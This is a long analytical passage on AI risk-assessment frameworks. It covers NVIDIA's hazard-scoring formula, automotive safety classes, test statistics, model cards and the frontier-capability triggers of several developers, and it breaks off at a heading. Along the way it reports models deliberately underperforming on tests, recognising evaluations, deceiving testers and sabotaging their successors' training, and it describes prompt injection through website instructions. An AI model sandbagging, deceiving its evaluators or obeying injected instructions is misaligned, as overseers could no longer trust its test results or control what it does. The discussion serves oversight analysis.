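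In the standard's table, the class depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ranks, although people often describe the method as multiplying them. A total of 7 gives class A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Because the scales are roughly logarithmic, adding the ranks is like multiplying the real quantities. If each step stands for a tenfold increase, going up one step on two scales means a hundredfold increase in risk.

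Two car hazards illustrate the difference. In one, the brakes fail without warning on a kind of mountain road that most drivers use less than once a year. In the other, a parking sensor often misjudges distances, but the driver notices and brakes, so the worst outcome is a light bruise.

| Hazard | NVIDIA's formula | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure on a mountain road | 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16 | S3 + E1 + C3 = 7, class A |
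| Parking sensor misjudges distances | 4 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 20 | S1 + E4 + C1 = 6, no safety class |

Carmakers also rate whether people can avoid the harm. In NVIDIA's framework, Simkin and colleagues use the word "controllability" when they define risk, but the factors in their formula are detectability and predictability. People can detect a problem and still be unable to avoid the harm, as when a driver notices immediately that the brakes have failed but can't stop the car.

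The carmakers' method has its own weaknesses. Krisper notes that an assessor can judge exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and that the choice can change the rating completely. The boundaries between exposure levels are also vague, since a situation that arises "a few times a year" is E2 and one that arises monthly is E3. Lowering a borderline case from class D to class C can halve the development effort, so a company has a reason to argue for the lower rating.

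NVIDIA already uses this standard for its vehicle products. It sets a safety goal for each hazard its car engineers identify and gives the goal a class from A to D. The company therefore has staff who routinely rate severity, and it could add a similar rating to its general formula. For hazards that don't cause physical injury, the rating would need to describe severity in other terms, such as the loss of a job or home.

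### Risk mitigation

A control earns credit by improving one or more of the five ratings, and Simkin and colleagues sort their suggestions accordingly:

| Rating to improve | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Filters on prompts and outputs; removing harmful examples from training data |
| Duration | Incident procedures; safety drills; returning to an earlier version of the model |
| Speed of onset | A person who approves important decisions; limits on requests; gradual release |
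| Detectability | Watermarks; automated tests of each new version |
| Predictability | Limits on the types of input; no web browsing or other tools |

The push bar on the inside of the door makes the hazard transient, which lowers the duration rating from 1 to 0.5. The daily hand count makes miscounts easily detectable, which lowers the detectability rating from 1 to 0.5. With both controls, the score falls from 18 to 2 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 12.5.

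That is a small reduction for a push bar that almost eliminates the danger. The formula also gives the two controls the same score: 2 × 2.5 × 3 = 15 with the push bar alone, and 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15 with the hand count alone. The scores wouldn't help a shop that could afford only one control choose between them, though a daily count does little for someone who needs to get out of a fire. Emert and colleagues defend exactly this use, comparing two safeguards on one product with one set of scales.

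NVIDIA's own example has a different problem. In its template, three controls, each aimed at one rating, reduce the disinformation hazard's score from 49 to 5, but no combination of ratings gives 49. If both brackets in the formula are doubled to remove the halves, the frequency multiplied by the two doubled brackets must equal 4 × 49 = 196, which is divisible by 7. But the frequency can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each doubled bracket can only be 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8, so their product cannot be divisible by 7. The nearest possible score is 48. The 49 may be a slip or left over from an earlier version of the table, and it hardly matters in a template, but it suggests that nobody calculated the example from the published values.

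If the starting score was really 48, the three controls can bring it down to 5 in just two ways. One of them is:

| Factor | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High, 4 | Very low, 1 | Blocking toxic prompts |
| Duration | Intermittent, 1 | Intermittent, 1 | None |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous, 2 | Rapid, 1 | Rate limiting |
| Detectability | Latent, 2 | Easily detectable, 0.5 | Hidden watermark |
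| Predictability | Random, 2 | Random, 2 | None |
| Score | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 | 1 × 2 × 2.5 = 5 | |

In both ways, the prompt filter has to reduce the frequency from the highest rating to the lowest. If it reduced the frequency only to "low", the remaining score in the table would be 10, and if only to "medium", 15. NVIDIA attaches no percentages to these ratings, but the proton therapy scale does, ranging from failures in 0.01% of cases for the lowest occurrence rating to more than 5% for the highest. If NVIDIA's ratings covered a similar range, the filter would have to stop about 99.8% of the harmful cases. That is a lot to expect when users can keep rewording their prompts until one gets through.

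The credit for the watermark is also questionable. Simkin and colleagues describe hidden watermarks as imperceptible to people, so someone who reads a false story won't notice one. A platform with the right software could scan for the watermark, but this helps only if the platform acts on the result. Visible labels would help readers more, but NVIDIA leaves those to developers who build on its models.

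Krisper objects more broadly to detectability ratings because detecting a hazard doesn't make it less harmful. A partial answer is that detection can limit the damage if it happens in time, for instance when a platform removes a fake video before many people have seen it. NVIDIA's list of detection measures mixes watermarks, which work after release, with tests that engineers run beforehand. A test that finds a flaw early enough to fix lowers the flaw's frequency, but it doesn't help the public notice the flaws that remain.

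Stelling and colleagues found no justification for the drop from 49 to 5, or for considering a residual score of 5 acceptable. A simple improvement would be to record all five ratings before and after each control. NVIDIA's template has room only for the two totals and a phrase such as "Reduce likelihood", so a reviewer can't see how much of the reduction the team attributed to the filter.

The credit also depends on whether the controls fail independently. NVIDIA's Guardrails software can check a user's prompt, steer the conversation, screen documents the model retrieves, inspect its use of tools and filter its answer. Simkin and colleagues reason that if one layer fails, the others remain effective. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. The carmakers' standard similarly lets a team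 divide a demanding safety requirement among several components, each with a lower class, only if the components are independent. NVIDIA's red teams test each guardrail separately, which shows how well each layer works but not how often all of them fail together.

### Risk evaluation and the tests behind it

In the last component, the team estimates the remaining risk, compares it with the initial risk and with NVIDIA's principles, and documents any trade-offs. For example, a filter that blocks toxic prompts might also block people who write about abuse they have suffered, which would reduce one risk but make the system less fair.

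A product usually has several hazards, and Simkin and colleagues give no rule for combining their scores. Adding them would penalise a team for listing hazards thoroughly, because ten hazards that score 5 each would look worse than one that scores 48. Taking the highest score would avoid this, but an approver might then overlook a product with many moderate hazards. It seems best to show the approver the complete list.

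The evaluation depends on the quality of its tests. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator runs a model through standard benchmarks and a team's own tests, and can repeat them automatically whenever the model changes. Other tools add noise to the inputs to check whether the model still performs well. Garak checks language models for known weaknesses, and human red teams look for weaknesses that benchmarks miss. Simkin and colleagues warn that overall benchmark results don't reliably show where a model is weak, and that benchmarks go out of date.

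The suggested benchmarks for a model's tendency to produce false or misleading content are TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE. TruthfulQA fits because its questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But FEVER tests whether a model can check a claim against evidence, and GLUE is a collection of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model could do well on both and still write convincing disinformation when a user asks for it.

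NVIDIA adjusts the amount of testing to the stage of development to save computing power. While a model is changing rapidly, Simkin and colleagues consider 50% confidence enough to show general trends. For results that go into the model card, they suggest 95% to 99%. They don't explain how they calculate confidence.

If confidence has its usual statistical meaning, accepting a lower level greatly reduces the number of test prompts needed. If a filter fails on about 5% of prompts, estimating the true rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 220 prompts at 50% confidence, 1,800 at 95% and 3,200 at 99%. At 50% confidence, the true rate will lie outside the estimated range about half the time. That is tolerable for an engineer checking whether today's version is much worse than yesterday's, but not for a committee deciding on a release.

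Rare failures take far more tests to detect than common ones. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, the team needs about 30,000 tests without that failure. A few hundred clean tests therefore give little support for rating a hazard's frequency "very low".

Even 99% confidence applies only to inputs like those in the test. The door team can film a representative sample of customers because customers' heights don't change in response to the camera. But people who attack a language model choose prompts to get past its filter, and they share the ones that work. A filter that stops 99% of the prompts in a test may stop far fewer a month later, so assessors need new evidence for the frequency rating as attacks improve.

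Stelling and colleagues also scored NVIDIA 0% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations. Under Simkin and colleagues' procedure, a team can score its own hazards, choose its own controls and run its own tests. The approver is therefore the main outside check at MR4 and MR5, but can check little if shown only two totals.

### Model cards as records

Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA stores all relevant data from the risk evaluation in its model cards. A customer who downloads a model may have no other information about its hazards.

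The published card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released on 4 June 2026, contains some of this data. NVIDIA warns that the model's skill at following instructions makes it more vulnerable to prompt injection, for example through instructions on a website it visits. Without proper security, an attacker could run code on the customer's computers. NVIDIA tells customers to add guardrails and filter the data that reaches the model. The card also lists nine characteristics, including age, disability and religion, across which NVIDIA tested for comparable outcomes.

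These warnings are specific and useful, and they state the main danger plainly. But the card's summary of limitations and risks has no MR score, no hazard scores before or after controls, and no confidence levels. It names performance measures, such as accuracy, but gives no results. One entry, whose wording was probably copied from another card, describes the intended users as people who work with "conversational AI models and image content", although the model only takes in and produces text.

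NVIDIA may have good reasons to keep some details private, since a list of attacks that get past a filter would help attackers. It could still publish the five ratings for each major hazard, the controls it assumed and the failure rate it measured with those controls in place. A company that connects Nemotron to its payment system currently learns from the card that it needs guardrails, but not how often the ones NVIDIA recommends would stop a hidden instruction to send money.

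## First checks used by companies that train frontier models

NVIDIA's preliminary assessment would be of little use to a company that makes only general-purpose language models, because nearly every model would get MR5 for its undefined capabilities. The most thorough studies involve hundreds of people and take months, so such a company still can't fully examine every version of every model. In the first stage, it therefore checks only whether a new model might have gained a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked.

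According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), companies mostly look for three dangerous abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping with serious cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour, which includes automating AI research. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

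### Anthropic's rule of 2024

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had unusually exact triggers, which were still in force under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In a preliminary assessment, staff compared a model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. If the model was "notably more capable", it needed a comprehensive assessment too. Either of these conditions was enough:

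- The model did notably better on automated tests in risky subjects, which Anthropic defined as a gain of four times or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out the model's abilities had accumulated.

A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

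Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a company doubles the computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, so that increases in effective compute across several releases counted together. Suppose each new model has three times the effective compute of its predecessor. The second release would have nine times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, which is above the fourfold trigger, so it would get a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, no release would have reached the trigger, and the fourth would have had 81 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model.

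The six-month condition covered improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts and tools. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the effect of these improvements. The two conditions were probably about equally strict. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a pace Anthropic has used as an illustration, it triples in six months and quadruples in just under eight.

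In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any of the company's capability thresholds. If it couldn't show this for a threshold, it would treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold and strengthen its safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

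Before October 2024 the interval was three months, and Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that it finished one round of evaluations three days late. The company then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. It also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underrated its models. The missing techniques still seem a more important failure than the delay, since they could have made a dangerous model look safe.

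### Anthropic's current policy

In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, which Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

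Anthropic had a similar problem with automated research. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said such automation was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released to the public and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models.

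Between these reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

Anthropic still uses a comparison with earlier models and a calendar interval, but it no longer attaches a multiple of compute to the comparison. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubled speed would mean, for example, an 81-fold gain in effective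 compute in a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain.

An outsider with access to the company's records could have checked whether a model had passed the fourfold mark, but "significantly more capable" leaves much more to Anthropic's discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks of Anthropic and four other companies have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request a review.

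The old numerical threshold was less reliable than it looked, though, because nobody had shown that danger rises in proportion to effective compute. A precise threshold is also of little help if the tests it triggers don't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

Under the policy, Anthropic can also pause when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

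### From quick comparison to simulated attack

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of test that its members commonly use, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Assessment | What testers want to know | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Is the model weaker than, or similar to, one already judged safe? | Days, mostly automated |
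| Bottleneck | Does it have a skill whose absence now holds attackers back, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work? | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying |
| Threat simulation | How much better do people do in a simulated attack with the model than without it? | Extremely resource-intensive |

At an even earlier step, some developers exempt any model trained with less than a set amount of computing power. The exemption doesn't cover specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. This exception matters because a small model of this kind could be more useful to a weapon maker than a much larger one trained on ordinary text. NVIDIA doesn't need the exception because its capability row rates the kind of task, whatever the model's size.

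A company can use a relative capability assessment to clear a model that is less capable than one it judged safe without safeguards. It can also clear a model that is about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards. If the model is more capable than every earlier one, the need for further testing depends on how close it might be to a dangerous threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real abilities. A small gain is more likely to require further testing when the model is close to the threshold. Some developers also run a fuller assessment after a set gain in capability or a set length of time, however far away the threshold seems.

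Companies that train many models can run these comparisons during training. The Frontier Model Forum calls comparisons made at this stage leading indicators. Testers might track how well a model predicts scientific text and look for a sudden departure from the usual trend. An unexpectedly low score is also a reason to investigate, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

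Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft tests its most capable models on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, as leading indicators of dangerous capabilities. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft assesses its dangerous capabilities in more depth and rates the risk from low to critical. It repeats the first check at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

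G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote a more lenient first check in the same month. It presumes that its model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below that threshold. If this check can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 tests in depth, using fine-tuning, tools and careful prompting to get the model's best performance. Comparing benchmark scores takes little work, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers often run and score the same benchmark differently. G42's model could therefore appear weaker than the other organisation's only because G42 used a different set-up.

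The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar comparison. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on suitable quick benchmarks, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and the provider must know of no difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The provider then does not need the independent outside evaluators that the code otherwise requires for that risk. The provider must also know the reference model in detail, so the reference will usually be one of its own models, which avoids much of the problem with G42's borrowed comparisons.

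By METR's count, nine companies' policies specify how often they evaluate their models. The nine include Microsoft, G42 and Amazon, but not NVIDIA.

### Two thresholds in sequence

A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe enough to release, so companies typically use two thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The first is an "enabling capability" that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level biology knowledge in a scenario where somebody wants to build a biological weapon. The second is the most risk the company will accept once the safeguards are in place. NVIDIA has not published either threshold.

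Companies also have to decide what to compare a model's risk with. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023. Other companies count only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If each new model adds a little risk, the total can grow a lot without any model crossing a threshold, which the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, ten models that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. A fixed baseline would show this increase, but companies could find it hard to stick to one if their competitors release riskier models.

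### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

Under its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon gives every frontier model a "maximal capability evaluation", which is meant to find the limit of what the model can do. A second evaluation checks whether the safeguards are adequate. Amazon has one capability threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it offers material help, beyond what public research and tools offer, that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Amazon re-evaluates a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities, but it doesn't specify a multiple of compute or a number of months that would trigger a re-evaluation.

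Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe how the company applied this framework to its largest model at the time. They began with automated benchmarks and compared the scores with those of an earlier model, Nova Pro. Human experts then looked at all three areas. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, later compared both models with a newer one:

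| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge relevant to weapons | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Finding mistakes in longer biology protocols | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

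Nova Premier did only slightly better than Nova Pro on tests of weapon-related biology and chemistry knowledge, but much better on practical laboratory problems. It did no better on the hacking challenges.

An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then gave Nova Premier 120 questions about biology. The model refused 17% and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. The experts scored the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

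To assess automated research, Amazon ran 100 simulations in which copies of a model worked on a complex project. Its automated judges flagged behaviour in 56% of the simulations with Nova Premier and 33% with Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the cases and found none that crossed its threshold. METR re-scored Nova Premier's attempts at six research-engineering tasks and found that each solution either didn't work or did much worse than the reference solution. Amazon judged Nova Premier safe to release.

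Amazon used its benchmarks differently from Anthropic or G42. Nova Premier had to go through the later stages even if it got a good result, so the first stage saved no work, but it could guide the experts. This is practical for a company that releases a few large models a year.

The testing fell short of the "maximal" evaluation described in the framework. In one hacking challenge, content filters stopped Nova Premier before it finished its attack. METR noticed that filters were also active in the simulated research scenarios, and recommended repeating some tests without them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test versions with fewer safety restrictions, because attackers may find ways around them. Nova Premier's unchanged hacking score may therefore partly reflect its filters, so it isn't strong evidence that the model's ability was unchanged.

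### A danger that the benchmarks missed

The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite is a useful test of quick comparisons because Amazon followed the benchmarks with a much larger study. On four of the five biology and chemistry benchmarks in the table, the model scored within two percentage points of Nova Premier, which had already been judged safe, so someone who looked only at those scores might well have cleared it. But Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. The model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold, and the company added filters and monitoring for the topic.

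The benchmarks covered biology and chemistry, so they were unlikely to reveal this ability. Nova Premier might have had the same ability, since Nemesys had asked it only about biology. Any gap in an approved model's tests therefore carries over to every later model that a company clears by comparing it with the approved one.

Small tests also make small gains hard to detect. The benchmark on correcting laboratory procedures has 108 questions, so the difference between Nova Premier's 48% and Nova 2.0 Lite's 49% is about one question. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, a score of 48% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A trigger set at a five-point gain would often go off by chance and often fail to go off when it should.

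### How cautious a quick check should be

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on to the full assessment rather than too few. But a quick check that sends on nearly every model saves little work. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a check catches 95% of those but also flags 40% of the safe ones. About 43 models go on to the full assessment, about 38 of them safe, and the company has cut its work by more than half. If the check flags 95% of the safe models, it cuts the work by only 5%. Anthropic's quick biology tests came close to this point once its models could pass most of them.

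Some of this caution takes very little effort. For each benchmark, Amazon reported Nova 2.0 Lite's best result from three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. This makes the newer model look as capable as possible, and overestimating its capability is safer than underestimating it.

How the tester runs the model can matter as much as the model itself. Of the hacking benchmark's 40 challenges, Nova Pro solved one without guidance and three with it, while the newer Nova 2.0 Lite solved four without guidance and six with it. If a tester had guided only Nova Pro, the scores would have been three and four, and Nova 2.0 Lite would have looked only slightly better.

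Whether a model meets a trigger also depends on whether the trigger is worded as an absolute or a relative gain. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2.0 Lite's gain on this benchmark as 7.5%, meaning 7.5 percentage points, but without guidance the model solved four times as many challenges as its predecessors. That result would have met a trigger of "twice as many" but not one of "ten percentage points".

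Poor testing nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is, so even a cautious trigger can miss a model that needs the second stage. If a company fully assesses every model that scores at least 60%, it will miss one that could score 65% with step-by-step reasoning but scores only 50% with the tester's plain prompts. Using the same prompts for a new model and the older one it is compared with helps only if poor testing lowers both scores by about the same amount. It fails when the newer model has a new skill, such as operating a computer, that the old test doesn't use. The Forum recommends that experts examine such skills separately, even if the model looks unremarkable on ordinary benchmarks.

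In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It also warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The first problem could make a quick test misleading, and the second could make the last tested model a poor guide to the next one.

### Why use case plays almost no part

Unlike NVIDIA's, none of these first checks includes a rating for industry. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a nuclear power plant has a clearly defined use, while a frontier model is a general-purpose technology. Its developer would have to rate it for every industry at once. A stated purpose also doesn't stop someone from using the model to get help with a weapon. Companies usually consider the deployment setting only later, when they decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. At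 that point, Meta considers whether it plans to keep a model closed, release it to a limited group or publish its weights.

These checks don't cover most everyday harm. A model passes if it can't help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, whether a customer uses it to suggest recipes or to reject mortgage applications. Companies deal with such uses elsewhere, for example in Anthropic's usage policy or Amazon's wider programme for responsible AI. But a usage policy sets out what customers may do, and doesn't by itself send the riskiest uses for specialist review.

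The checks can also miss risks from autonomy. Nova Act, Amazon's service for agents that do tasks in a web browser, runs on a customised version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues write that their evaluation is "also indicative" of the model behind Nova Act. That may be true for weapons knowledge, but none of Amazon's three thresholds covers an agent that clicks the wrong button and buys the wrong thing. NVIDIA would give the agent a separate rating for autonomy.

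Anthropic's current policy again considers use and autonomy in one area. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could carry out sabotage. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mainly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic must also include in its next Risk Report any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It can write such a rule because it knows how its own staff use the model, whereas it is much harder to know how millions of customers do.

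## Planning for frontier models that the company does not yet build

Anthropic and Amazon wrote rules for models they were already building, but Simkin and colleagues wrote theirs for frontier models that NVIDIA said it was not developing. They therefore had to decide in advance how the company would recognise a frontier model and what it would do next. Ten months after their rules took effect, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model that anyone can download and that the company describes as "frontier-scale" in its model card (NVIDIA, 2026).

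### What NVIDIA promised in advance

Simkin and colleagues put every frontier model in MR5, so it needs a detailed assessment and a committee's approval. They expect four hazards in particular, and they name public tests that could give early warning of them:

| Hazard | Example | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems | MBPP, a set of programming problems, if adapted |
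| Weapons of mass destruction | Helping someone develop or use a biological weapon | WMDP; MoleculeNet, if repurposed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Running a disinformation campaign | TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE |
| Discrimination at scale | Treating a group of people unlawfully across many decisions | BBQ and BOLD, which look for bias in a model's answers |

These tests provide little evidence on which to base a decision. For example, WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. A model's score on such questions may barely change while its practical laboratory skill improves a lot, as with Amazon's Nova Premier. Simkin and colleagues accept that few public benchmarks target frontier risks directly. They plan to add red teams and stress-test frontier models against "extreme but plausible scenarios", but don't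 describe any.

Unlike most frontier developers, NVIDIA includes manipulation and discrimination in its list of risks, but the list has no entry for a model that pursues goals nobody gave it or deceives its testers. Autonomy appears elsewhere in the framework as a rating and as something teams can restrict, for example by stopping a model from setting itself new sub-goals or carrying out long tasks. These restrictions control the autonomy that designers know about, but the designers may not expect a model to mislead them.

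NVIDIA's firmest promise is that if a model shows frontier capabilities before release, the company will "initially" let only essential staff access its weights, under strict security. NVIDIA will also add safeguards to fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer, its software for adapting models, to make it harder for users to train the model on dangerous tasks or to refuse less often. As a last resort, the company could withdraw or delete the model. Simkin and colleagues set no deadline for having these measures ready, and they don't say what would end the initial restriction on the weights.

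### A definition that a follower never meets

Someone has to recognise that a model is at the frontier before anyone can restrict its weights. Under NVIDIA's definition, a frontier model must exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence".

Suppose the best model in the world scores 50 on some scale of ability, and the leaders gain 20 points a year. A company that stays six months behind them starts at 40 and reaches 80 after two years. Its new model is far more capable than any that existed when it wrote its policy, but the company has still never built a frontier model, because the leaders are now at 90. If a model needs a score of 70 to be useful to a weapon maker, the company reached that score after eighteen months, and its plan for frontier models still had not taken effect.

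Ultra may be a real example. OpenAI released GPT-5, then one of the most advanced models, in August 2025, the month NVIDIA's current text took effect. The scores OpenAI announced are close to those NVIDIA published for Ultra the following June:

| Test | GPT-5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), no tools | 85.7% | 87.0% |
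| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), no tools | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The comparison is rough because companies run these tests differently. NVIDIA also lists data connected with all three tests among Ultra's training sources, so the scores may overstate its abilities. Still, abilities that were at the frontier when NVIDIA's rules took effect seem to have fallen outside its definition ten months later. They were just as dangerous by then, although one more model with them may have added less danger.

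OpenAI used a similar comparison when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer calls this comparison "a moving target" and objects that OpenAI made the judgment by its own internal framework, with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations, and each such release makes the next one look less unusual.

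NVIDIA's definition is also hard to apply to leading models. The most advanced models in existence include ones that other companies have built but not released, and NVIDIA can't test those. A team could therefore wrongly believe that its model is the best in the world, or argue that a rival probably has a better one and skip the restriction.

It would be simpler to drop the comparison and name the abilities that matter, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. If NVIDIA wants to keep a comparison, it could use the best models available on a fixed date. The MR score already works without a comparison, so the restriction on weights could apply to every MR5 language model until the committee has approved its release.

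### What xAI and Magic planned

Two other companies published plans for models they didn't yet have. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft *Risk Management Framework* that it expected to apply to future models "not currently in development". A week later it launched Grok 3, which the draft did not cover.

xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. The new version came out on 20 August, about six weeks after xAI had released Grok 4. So the company launched two major models between announcing a plan and finishing it.

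xAI's final text was more specific than NVIDIA's. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons, and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The 50% limit on lying is very lenient, but anyone who runs the test can check whether a model meets it.

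Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in July 2024. The policy set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. Once a Magic model scored above that, the company would need a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and a plan for safeguards before releasing the model or developing it much further. If the tests weren't ready, Magic would halt development until they were.

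Magic's threshold doesn't rise when a competitor improves, so a company that always trails the leaders will still reach it. The threshold's weakness is that programming contests are only loosely related to the dangers Magic listed, which included cyberattacks and automated AI research. The benchmark also keeps gaining problems, so 50% may be harder to reach on one year's set than on another's. Other developers soon passed 50%, including DeepSeek, which reported 66% for its R1 model in January 2025. Magic does not appear to have announced a model that did, so outsiders have not been able to see whether it would keep its promise.

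### What an early promise is worth

A company can set a threshold more honestly before it knows which of its products will cross it. Once a model has cost a hundred million dollars to train and has a launch date, the people choosing the threshold know which choice would delay the launch. Early planning also gives the company time to prepare. A good test for biological weapons may take months to build, and Magic's rule would have penalized a late start.

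A published plan also gives outsiders commitments to hold the company to. The Midas Project could say exactly when xAI was late because xAI had named a deadline. Whether that criticism sped up the final version is unknown.

The case against such plans is that they do not constrain the company until it has the product, and by then the company can change them. Anthropic may have had good reasons to replace its fourfold compute trigger after its models had become harder to clear, but nobody outside the company had to agree. NVIDIA promises to review its framework regularly, but a review could loosen the rules as well as tighten them. Much of its plan is also too vague to break. For example, NVIDIA could restrict access to a model's weights for a few hours, then publish them, and still say that it had "initially" restricted access.

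The law may eventually make these promises binding. Under California's SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for each violation if it fails to follow its own published framework for frontier models. NVIDIA's revenue is far above that level, but its plan would become enforceable under the Act only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting every addition and multiplication the chips perform. Simkin and colleagues consider such compute thresholds a poorer guide to risk than their own criteria.

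### Nemotron 3 Ultra as a test case

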